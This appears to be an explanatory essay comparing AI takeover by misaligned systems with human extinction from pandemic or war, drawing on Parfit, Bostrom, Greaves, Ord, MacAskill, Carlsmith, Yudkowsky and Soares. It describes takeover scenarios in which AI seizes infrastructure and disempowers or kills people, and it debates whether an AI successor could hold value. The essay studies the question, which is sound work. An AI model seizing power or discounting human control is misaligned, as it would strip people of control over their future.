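# Is a takeover by misaligned AI worse than human extinction from other causes?

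## What is being compared

Writers on the long-run future of humanity often discuss human extinction, from a nuclear war or a pandemic for example, together with a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues goals nobody meant it to have. In both cases, people permanently lose control over the future. But the resulting worlds would be very different, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which would be worse.

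Suppose somebody releases an engineered pathogen that kills every human. The power stations run down, the computers stop and forests grow over the cities. Many other animals live on. No spacecraft leaves Earth again, unless another species evolves that can build one.

Suppose instead that a company trains an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its engineers intended. The system and its copies gain control of factories, weapons and communications, and nobody can take that control back. The AI might kill everyone, or leave some or most people alive. It then builds more computers and power plants on Earth and eventually sends probes to settle other star systems and build there too.

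After the pandemic no human is alive, whereas after the takeover billions might be. Only the takeover leaves a successor, a powerful AI, and much depends on whether it has experiences, whether they are good, and whether it pursues anything worthwhile. After the pandemic the rest of the universe goes unused, at least until a new intelligent species evolves or aliens arrive, whereas after the takeover the AI controls it and may be able to keep everyone else out.

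### The terms

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of the people they take it from, whether or not anyone dies. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales similarly takes it to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. The systems could dominate people, by exercising illegitimate power over them, or incapacitate them, so that they can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives. They could also disenfranchise humanity, which would then have no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A disenfranchised person might still eat well and have friends, but disenfranchisement matters most for the far future, because whoever makes those decisions settles what becomes of everything beyond Earth. Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment would be bad, and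 remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different case from a democracy's.

A takeover by misaligned AI would not necessarily kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that humanity would die out in only about one takeover in four. The guess is that low even though it covers only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, not counting power they gain from humans through deals they largely honour.

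It is not always clear what counts as a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could replace human labour and thinking bit by bit, until votes and consumer choices have little influence. Nobody seizes power on a particular day, but the result is still a takeover if people end up permanently powerless against their will. It is not a takeover if they knowingly and willingly hand over control.

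*Misaligned AI* is AI whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. Developers may specify the wrong objective, or they may reward the right behaviour in training without knowing which of many possible goals produces it. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, such a system could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious, since it could harm people by consuming resources that they need. A misaligned AI's goals are not necessarily bad. If a tyrant's engineers built an AI to serve the tyrant, and it came to care about everybody's welfare instead, it would be misaligned.

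*Human extinction* means that no humans or their descendants remain, including any later species and people who have moved their minds into computers. AI may still exist. *Total extinction* means that no intelligent life or AI that began on Earth remains, where "intelligent" means roughly able to build a civilisation. An AI that killed every human and then spread across the galaxy would cause human extinction but not total extinction. Many writers use "extinction" for either. *Ordinary extinction* is human extinction by nuclear war, pandemic or another cause that leaves no AI successor.

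*Reachable resources* are the matter and energy in the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. That part is finite, because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. On a map that stretches along with the universe, a ship moving at constant speed v from today onwards covers a distance

R = ∫ v / a(t) dt

where a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size now. Because a(t) grows faster and faster, the total stays finite even if the ship travels for ever. At the speed of light it gives the edge of what the philosopher Toby Ord named the "affectable universe", a term that appears in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Slower ships get less. The distance shrinks in proportion to the speed and the volume with its cube, so a civilisation that travels at half the speed of light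 can reach only an eighth of the affectable universe.

*A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, while the observable universe holds about 6 × 10²². The observable universe therefore holds about thirty times as many stars as anyone from Earth could ever visit.

The terms combine as follows.

| What happens | Who is alive on Earth | Who has the reachable resources | Human extinction? | Total extinction? |
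|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | People | People and their descendants | No | No |
| A pandemic kills everyone and no AI carries on | Animals and plants | Nobody, unless a new species or aliens come later | Yes | Yes, unless a new species evolves |
| AI takes over and spares some people | People, without control | The AI | No | No |
| AI takes over and everyone dies | No people | The AI | Yes | No |
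| AI takes over, everyone dies, and the AI later breaks down | No people | Nobody, unless a new species or aliens come later | Yes | Yes, unless a new species evolves |

The main comparison is between the pandemic and a takeover in which the AI lasts, with or without human survivors. An AI that destroyed humanity and then broke down would leave much the same world as the pandemic.

### Why the far future weighs so much

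Most people first judge a disaster by how many people it kills. By that measure, a pandemic that kills everyone is worse than a takeover that kills half. Many of the arguments about AI takeover use a different measure, and they usually start from a comparison near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit, a British moral philosopher, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater.

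Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. They are right if the measure is deaths, because the second war kills only another 1% of people. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the 99% war can rebuild, nearly all of human history is still to come, but none of it will happen if everyone dies.

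Parfit expected two groups that otherwise disagree to support his view. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would object to extinction because it prevents all future happiness. People who put little value on that sum and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would object just as strongly, because the greatest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries.

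Parfit didn't need to consider what might replace humanity, because a nuclear war leaves no successor. Misaligned AI adds a fourth outcome to his three, in which everyone dies or loses control and the AI carries on for the next billion years. Whether this is better than, worse than or about as bad as the war that kills 100% depends on what the AI does in that time.

A misaligned AI that took over would also have far more than the Earth's resources to use. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star can support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion lives. If computers can run human minds, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ lives a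 second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure matters more than expanding into space quickly, at least to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting that risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The phrase "astronomical waste" first meant the value lost through delay, but according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use it to mean expansion that fails or goes wrong. Ordinary extinction is clearly a failure. In a takeover, the expansion goes ahead under the AI's control, and it is an open question how much of it is waste.

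Not everyone gives the far future this much weight. In his own paper, Bostrom also considers a rival, "person-affecting" form of utilitarianism, on which our obligations are chiefly to people who exist now or who will come to exist, and the absence of a possible happy person is no loss. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the settled galaxies, then on this view extinction would deprive each of the six billion people alive in 2003 of about 40 years of life. Bostrom called that a large disaster, comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and the great difference Parfit saw between killing 99% and 100% of people would almost disappear. Bostrom added that the difference could become large again if people alive today have even a 1% chance of surviving long enough to live in the settled galaxies, because the benefit to them might be enormous.

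### A scale for how bad each outcome is

A numerical scale is easier to follow than talk of "worse" and "much worse". This report assigns a value of 1 to a future under human control and 0 to a reachable universe that stays empty forever. The *value share* of any other outcome is its value as a fraction of the human future's value. Its loss is 1 minus its value share, so takeover is worse than ordinary extinction exactly when its value share is lower than extinction's.

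This report defines the fractions using gambles, as MacAskill (2025) does with Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote part of *Better Futures*. An outcome has a value share of 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the human future and a 70% chance of the empty universe. A share can be above 1 if an AI did better than people would have done, or below 0, since a galaxy full of suffering might be worse than an empty one. Ordinary extinction need not sit at exactly 0 either, because somebody else may eventually use the space. The scale does not suit every moral view. MacAskill grants that someone could reasonably think some pairs of outcomes are impossible to rank, or reject impartial goodness altogether.

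A value share of 1 stands for the value of human control averaged over all the ways things might go, well or badly, which may be far below the best that people could achieve. MacAskill uses a scale on which near-term extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100%, and he suspects that a future in which humanity survives would average less than 10%. If it averages 10% and the future after an AI takeover averages 5%, the AI future has a value share of 0.5. An AI successor can therefore match the value of human control more easily if we expect less from humanity.

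None of this concerns how likely either disaster is. When Toby Ord put the total existential risk this century at 16%, a figure that appears in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that was an estimate of probability. The formula for expected loss in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps likelihood and severity apart:

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

Here E is the event, P(E) is its probability, and L is the loss, which is zero if the event does not happen. E[L | E] is the average loss if it does happen. Suppose a pandemic that kills everyone has a 1% chance and a loss of 0.9, while an AI takeover has a 10% chance and a loss of 0.6. The takeover then accounts for 0.06 of expected loss and the pandemic for 0.009, so there is good reason to look at AI first when spending money on prevention. But the takeover is still the less bad outcome, because that ranking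 depends only on E[L | E]. Greenblatt's one in four is also conditional on a takeover happening.

The question has four broad answers. The first is that the two outcomes are about equally bad, since each loses nearly everything a human future could have held. MacAskill groups them as futures of roughly zero value for this reason. The second is that takeover is worse, because the AI would occupy space that others might have used better. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares expects humanity's current approach to AI to turn out drastically worse than what a random alien species would produce. The third is that takeover is less bad, because an AI successor might have experiences or goals of real worth, and might let some people live. The fourth is that the comparison should depend on the people who would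 die, the wrong that someone would do them, or the survival of humanity for its own sake, rather than on the total value of the far future.

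## How definitions of existential catastrophe treat the two

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They did not have to agree on whether extinction from AI would be as bad as extinction from a virus, or on what "extinction" means. Someone could sign whether they expected AI to kill every human and then build a splendid civilisation or to leave nothing of value.

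Philosophers usually class both human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as *existential catastrophes*, which are roughly events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Three cases show how the exact definitions differ. In the *pandemic*, everyone dies and no AI survives. In the *barren takeover*, an AI kills everyone and fills the reachable universe with machines that feel nothing and do nothing worthwhile. In the *thriving takeover*, AIs kill everyone and then live good lives for billions of years.

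### Who has to survive

Some writers look only at whether humans survive. Critch and Krueger (2020) chose human extinction as the subject of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humans cannot survive the conditions it brings about. They think such a system could easily bring about those conditions, because people need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work on the seabed and on Mars.

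By this standard the three cases are alike, since everyone dies in each, and what the AIs do afterwards makes no difference. But an AI that seized permanent control and kept eight billion people in comfort would not be misaligned in this sense. If Greenblatt is right that humanity would die out in only about one takeover in four, the standard leaves out most takeovers. Critch and Krueger also leave open whether humanity would be extinct if the only people left were digital copies of human minds.

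In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) rejects the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as a definition of existential catastrophe, because our descendants could evolve into another species without anything going wrong. Replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view either, if the AI has what makes humans special among Earth's species, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad). Her improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does.

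The definition classifies the two takeovers differently because it includes the word "sentient". The barren takeover leaves only unfeeling machines, so it is an extinction, like the pandemic, while the thriving takeover is not. Greaves adds that an AI with no experiences might still create large numbers of other beings with good lives, and that this need not be a catastrophe even if humanity dies out. Whether the AI in charge is sentient therefore matters less than whether anyone in its civilisation has a life worth living.

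Any definition in terms of extinction can also date the disaster too late. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime did most of the damage when it took power. An AI could likewise take over, keep a small human population for a thousand years and then let it die out. Few people would say that the catastrophe began only at the end of that period.

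### Lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 version adds that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable development.

The pandemic fits the first half of the definition if no other species on Earth ever becomes intelligent enough to build a civilisation. The barren takeover fits only the second half, because the AI is intelligent and began on Earth, but nothing desirable ever develops. (One could object that a machine is not "life", but then the thriving AIs would not be life either.) The thriving takeover may fit neither half. If the AIs' lives are as desirable as ours would have been, Earth-originating intelligent life has kept its potential, although every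 human is dead.

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups, and badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, appears in two of them. One group is "bangs", sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. In his example, an AI turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. This fits the definition awkwardly, since the calculator is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. The other group is "shrieks", in which some advanced form of civilisation arises but realises only a tiny part of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom notes that identifying which futures are shrieks requires first deciding what is desirable.

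Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. Whether an event fits the definition depends largely on who counts as part of humanity. Ord writes that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word "humanity" should include them (quoted in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2021).

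A moral agent is usually someone who can tell right from wrong and act accordingly. If the thriving AIs can do this, they are part of humanity in Ord's sense and fulfil humanity's potential, even though they killed every human. If they enjoy their lives but have no grasp of right and wrong, the note does not cover them. Ord probably did not have such AIs in mind, but misaligned AIs could well be like this.

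The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith raises a further difficulty in a footnote. Ord deliberately does not specify how the futures still open to humanity determine its potential. Suppose potential means the best future still open, however unlikely. The AI in the barren takeover could fill the universe with joy if it wanted to, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window if he wanted to. If that AI is a moral agent, and so part of humanity, the takeover has destroyed no potential. That conclusion is plainly wrong, and the obvious fix is to give less weight to less likely futures. But potential then becomes very similar to expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

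Carlsmith loosely follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take, but he lets readers substitute their own definition. Five premises of his argument lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. A sixth, which he argues for separately, is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the first five and reject the sixth, for example because the AIs might be conscious and happy, or might share some of our values. His own concern is disempowerment that nobody intended. He thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly.

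### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition based on expected value. They imagined a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so on Bostrom's wording there may have been no existential catastrophe, even though people had every reason to prevent the regime from taking power. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If an AI takes over and leaves people a 5% chance of regaining control, most of the expected value is lost at the takeover. Losing that chance later would remove the rest and be a second existential catastrophe.

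They also named the opposite, an *existential eucatastrophe*, after which there is much more expected value than before. The thriving takeover is therefore a catastrophe if the AIs' civilisation is worth a tenth of what ours would have been, a eucatastrophe if it is worth ten times as much, and neither if the two are worth the same. "Value" here means whatever we care about, so somebody who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake can value the AIs' civilisation less because humanity did not survive.

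But a large fraction of what? Suppose that alien civilisations too far away for us ever to meet have a total value of 9, and that humanity's future has a value of 1. If everyone on Earth dies, the universe loses only a tenth of its value, which hardly sounds like a large fraction. Greaves therefore measures the loss against the expected value of the future of humanity, by which she means the amount that would disappear if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

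E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

where V is value, E[V] is its expected amount as things stand, E_C[V] is the expected amount if C happens, and E_X[V] is the expected amount if humanity immediately dies out. The number α is the large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and considers 50% reasonable too.

This formula measures losses against ordinary extinction, so ordinary extinction always counts as a catastrophe. If extinction leaves the universe empty, the barren takeover loses just as much value. A thriving takeover with a value share of 0.3 loses 70% of the value at stake, so it is a catastrophe if the threshold α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

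The words "if C happens" need careful interpretation. Carlsmith pointed out that on a subjective notion of expected value, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe, because it would lower our expectations. Greaves describes a similar case, in which a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make its rule permanent and people later find out. She prefers to consider only what the event would cause. The discovery is then bad news about a catastrophe that has already happened, because it does not make the dictatorship permanent. The same would be true if people discovered that an AI had secretly been in control for ten years.

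The benchmark works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad. On some views it would not be, and Greaves accepts that anyone who holds such a view needs a different benchmark.

### The 2025 dispute over "extinction"

These differences caused confusion in March 2025, when the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate week. Participants voted on whether extra work on reducing the chance of "our" extinction would do more good than work on improving futures in which we survive. In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), the organisers defined "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the future's value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. They stated explicitly that the thriving takeover did not count as extinction, so anyone who thought it both bad and likely had a reason to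 vote for improving the future.

MacAskill expected the word to trip people up, and proposed the distinction between human extinction and total extinction. The debate was about total extinction. He pointed out that most work on AI safety then falls on the other side, under improving futures in which "we" survive, even if its purpose is to stop an AI from killing every human being. He suggested four separate aims:

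- making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all;
- making human-controlled futures better;
- making AI-controlled futures better;
- making human-controlled futures more likely.

The votes and comments in *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) suggest that he was right to worry. One voter complained that the definition completely changed the meaning of the question, since an AI could kill every biological human this century without causing "extinction" as long as the AI itself survived. This voter ignored the definition and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction risk. Another participant followed the definition, classed nearly all work on AI risk as improving the future, and voted the other way. Two people who both wanted to prevent an AI takeover could therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale.

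An organiser then suggested defining extinction by moral value. A world with morally valuable digital minds would not count as extinct, but a world taken over by an intelligent AI with no consciousness or moral value would. Greaves draws roughly the same line with the word "sentient". A participant replied that this built a moral judgement into the question, so people who do not believe in objective moral facts might never agree on which worlds were extinct. The participant also asked how to classify a world in which one small component of an otherwise worthless AI had a little moral value. The participant preferred to use MacAskill's four aims and compare the first and fourth with the second and third.

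The objection is good if the purpose is to count votes, since voters need to know what they are voting on before they settle their ethics. It has less force against a definition of *catastrophe*, because the word means something bad, and nobody can decide whether the thriving takeover is a catastrophe without some view about whether the AIs' lives matter.

Greenblatt raised a harder case in a comment on the announcement. Misaligned AIs whose own goals have almost no value take over, but they keep most humans alive, partly out of slight kindness. Some good things also happen elsewhere in space because other agents who share our values have in effect traded with the AIs for them. This is not extinction, and the future is not quite valueless. Greenblatt still thought it somewhat worse than the end of all life on Earth, because aliens might have made better use of the space. A definition that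 only separates "extinct" from "not extinct" would rank the two the other way round. The organiser was unsure how to treat AI takeover and considered going back to literal extinction as the criterion.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's *Better Futures*, published that August, sorts futures by value rather than by who is left. It treats the expected value of the future as a product of two factors:

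expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

*Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a fraction of the best feasible future. MacAskill gives the example of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best. Removing all risk of not surviving would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

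The product has no term for futures in which we do not survive, so they count as zero. The pandemic and the barren takeover both lead to such futures. The thriving takeover is harder to classify. It involves both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which MacAskill gives as examples of not surviving. But the survival factor is about lost value, and he allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if the systems came to the right moral views and acted on them. If survival is judged by value, the thriving takeover counts as surviving.

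Leaving out a term for takeover is reasonable if a typical takeover would make the future almost worthless, as MacAskill assumes. Otherwise, it overstates the gain from removing the risk. Suppose the 20% chance of not surviving is made up of a 2% chance of ordinary extinction and an 18% chance of takeover. Suppose also that a human future is worth 10% of the best feasible future, and a future after takeover is worth half as much as a human one. Preventing extinction then gains 0.02 × 0.1 and preventing takeover gains 0.18 × 0.05, for a total of 1.1% of the best feasible future instead of 2%.

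The verdicts of the various definitions are as follows.

| Definition | Pandemic | Barren takeover | Thriving takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger: humans cannot survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life ends or loses its potential | Yes | Yes, through lost potential | No, if the AIs' lives are desirable enough |
| Ord: humanity loses its long-term potential | Yes | Yes, unless potential includes very unlikely futures and the AI is a moral agent | No, if the AIs are moral agents |
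| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves: a large fraction of expected value disappears | Yes | Yes | Only if the AIs' civilisation is worth much less than ours |
| Debate-week organisers: "our" extinction | Yes | Disputed | No |
| MacAskill: not Surviving | Yes | Yes | No, if value decides |

### The same category, but not equally bad

Most of these definitions put the pandemic and the barren takeover in one category, but that doesn't make them equally bad. Seismologists call any earthquake of magnitude 8 or more "great", though a magnitude 9 earthquake releases about thirty times as much energy as a magnitude 8. Existential catastrophe is a similarly broad category. Bostrom defined it using a grid that sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severely. The worst box, for global "terminal" risks, includes both the annihilation of humankind and damage that cripples it irreversibly. His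 list of bangs also groups nuclear war, superintelligence and engineered disease together, but he ordered it by his guess at how likely each is to cause extinction, not by how bad each would be.

Taking aliens into account would not let definitions in terms of potential rank AI takeover against extinction from other causes, because those definitions concern only the potential of humanity or of life from Earth. Aliens appear in Bostrom's classification only as a threat, a civilisation that might conquer our descendants in the distant future. Greaves sets aliens aside, arguing that the end of life from Earth should still count as a catastrophe if an unrelated civilisation exists elsewhere, and that the pleasures of aliens we never contact are not part of the value of humanity's future.

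Her formula can still account for aliens whose prospects depend on what happens here. Suppose that after the pandemic aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe and achieve 20% of the value people would have achieved. Ordinary extinction would then lose 0.8 of the value of the human future, while a barren takeover that kept the aliens out would lose all of it. Greaves calls the amount lost through extinction, here 0.8, the value of the future of humanity, so the takeover would destroy 125% of that value (1 ÷ 0.8). Both events exceed the 90% threshold, but the takeover is a quarter worse.

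## The view that both are about equally bad

People who think takeover and ordinary extinction are about equally bad believe that nothing the AI did with the reachable resources would be worth much. They don't need to think it would be cruel. On their view, galaxies full of the AI's working machinery would have about as much value as galaxies full of rock. The survival factor MacAskill uses rests on the same assumption.

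### The paperclip maker

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the standard illustration. He argued that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might give it that goal through a design mistake. The AI would then turn the Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It would do billions of years of skilled engineering for nothing that a person could care about.

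Bostrom thought that even a very intelligent AI would have no reason to give up a silly goal. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting art by its current goal, and would reject the switch because it can predict that it would lead to fewer paperclips. He made this argument only for an AI with one clearly identified top goal, and allowed that it need not apply to humans, whose drives compete and shift. It may not apply neatly to the first powerful AIs either. Soares, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, expects them to be a tangle of makeshift mechanisms with no separate "goal" part, whose eventual aims depend on how they resolve their own contradictions. This doesn't make Soares more hopeful, because he sees nothing that would push that process towards aims we would like.

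Paperclips are an easy case, since nobody values them in bulk. An AI trained by humans might have goals much closer to ours. Bostrom briefly mentioned a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. The argument that a takeover would lose nearly all value depends on whether such near misses are also close to worthless.

### Why a near miss might lose nearly everything

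Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the two outcomes are often about equally bad. Human values have many parts, and Yudkowsky thought that a future missing just one of certain parts would be almost worthless, even if an AI pursued all the others perfectly.

His main example is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. An AI might share nearly all our values, including joy, friendship and discovery, but lack this one. It would use some of its resources to find the best possible experience and, once further searching was no longer worthwhile, use the rest to replay that experience in every galaxy until the stars burned out.

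How much is lost depends on what a repetition is worth. Suppose the best experience lasts a day, and each replay is worth 99% as much as the one before. The value of all the replays, measured in days, is then

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If replays add little value, the AI could run the day 10³⁰ times and still produce no more value than a hundred first-time days. But if every replay is worth as much as the first, the same universe contains 10³⁰ days of the greatest happiness possible, and someone who judges outcomes only by adding up happiness should consider it extremely good.

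Yudkowsky gave two further examples. In the first, an AI values the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to anything real, so it creates minds that feel they have made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when they have not. In the second, an AI makes real discoveries but has no experiences, and nobody else is there to enjoy them. He said he did not know whether the second case was possible.

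This argument depends on how the parts of value combine. If ten equally important parts add up, an AI that lacks one of them loses a tenth of the value, but if they multiply, it loses everything. Yudkowsky said that more than one part works like a factor in a product, not that every part does.

Yudkowsky argued that the missing part would not turn up by itself, because valuable things come into being when somebody who values them works to create them. Even an agent that has to do science need not have human curiosity. It needs to explore, but only until it has found a good enough method, whereas people want novelty for its own sake. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, applies the same point to an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes. According to the entry *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, the AI would not tire of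 the cubes, because boredom is an accident of our biology and ancestry, and if it did get bored, it would be bored by different things.

### How strong is the argument?

The examples show that some missing parts would be disastrous, at least to people who share Yudkowsky's values, but not that most small errors would be. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives the closest thing he has found to a general argument for the broader claim. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

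Take an AI that wants as many smiling faces as possible. In everyday life smiles go with happiness, so a weak AI with this goal might tell good jokes. A superintelligence can choose among all the arrangements of matter it could build, and the one with the most smiles is probably a galaxy of tiny moulded faces. Let U be the true value of an arrangement and W the slightly wrong measure that the AI maximises. The claim is that

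E[U | W at its maximum] ≈ E[U]

The right-hand side is the average true value of a random arrangement of matter, which is about zero. The AI's favourite arrangement therefore has about zero value too.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. The formula holds only if the link between U and W breaks completely at the extreme, and someone would have to explain when and why it does. He also reports an objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are a rather special kind of small difference, because they delete a whole component. An AI that valued novelty only a little less than we do might create a future nearly as good as ours.

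Carlsmith worries that the argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happy lives inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy all value if they ran the universe. The argument doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be before it applies, so taken at face value, it implies that nearly everyone would be as bad as a paperclip maker by everyone else's values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

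If he is right, small differences in values do not always destroy a future, and the argument works only if the AI's values are further from ours than ours are from each other. They may well be, though training on human writing could narrow the distance. If he is wrong, most human futures would be nearly worthless too, which makes it harder to claim that takeover and extinction are about equally bad. If only one human-controlled future in a hundred gets its values right and the rest are worth nothing, human-controlled futures average 1% of the value of the best. An AI future worth 0.2% of the best then has a value share of 0.2, which is not close to zero.

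### Soares's estimates

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for what would follow a takeover, but Soares did in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). It sorts futures into seven bins, which are mostly the work of Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger.

| Bin | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value is realised |
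| Weak Utopia | More than 5% is lost, but the future is at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
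| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares put about 90% on misaligned AI leading to a universe that largely lacks conscious experience and about 10% on it leading to one that is better than nothing. If the better cases average a tenth of the value of a human-controlled future, the expected value of a takeover is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the value of that future. Takeover then loses 99% of the value and extinction loses 100%, provided that the universe would otherwise stay empty, so the two are about equally bad. If the better cases were as good as human control, the expected value of a takeover would be 10% instead.

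Humans aided by superintelligence are given a practically 100% chance of reaching Strong Utopia. This scenario assumes that people have already solved every problem involved in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want, so the figure is little guide to how well a real civilisation with obedient AI would do.

In Soares's third scenario, a random alien species that controls its own AI takes over our part of the universe. His best guess was that the aliens' future would be "a whole lot better than an empty universe", with sentient sadists fairly rare, but he was much less sure here. He put the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at only one to two or one to three, and gave about a one-in-four chance that his thinking on the subject contained huge mistakes.

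Soares called all these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff. The 90% also depends heavily on a theory of consciousness that he only sketched. He believes that experience is a fairly accidental result of human evolution, and that a process can steer the world very powerfully without having experiences. If experience arises more easily than he believes, a good part of the 90% belongs in other categories, and some of it may belong in the dystopias.

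### A universe of puppet shows

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were also answering people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, given that we succeeded earlier species. In the supplement to their book, under the heading *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they do care. They want a future full of strange minds, including artificial ones, but they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to prevent it.

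Part of their reason is that the AI might not be conscious. But even a conscious AI, they argue, would be unlikely to want a universe of flourishing minds in particular, so the galaxies it reshaped would probably be "empty and lifeless places". This second argument is stronger because it holds even if the AI is conscious. If the AI were conscious but built only unconscious machines, it would add just one conscious life to the universe, though perhaps a very large one.

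Soares uses a parable to address the hope that a complicated AI would at least do complicated things. In it, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human shapes perform dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. No two puppets speak the same lines, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, as static on a screen is. But they have no audience, because the AI has had itself taken apart and replaced by unfeeling machines that make puppet shows more efficiently.

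The parable describes a possible outcome but gives no reason to think it likely. An AI might instead find conscious workers useful, or keep some desire for companionship. Still, the parable is a reason not to infer worth from intelligence or variety alone.

### Do both outcomes round to zero?

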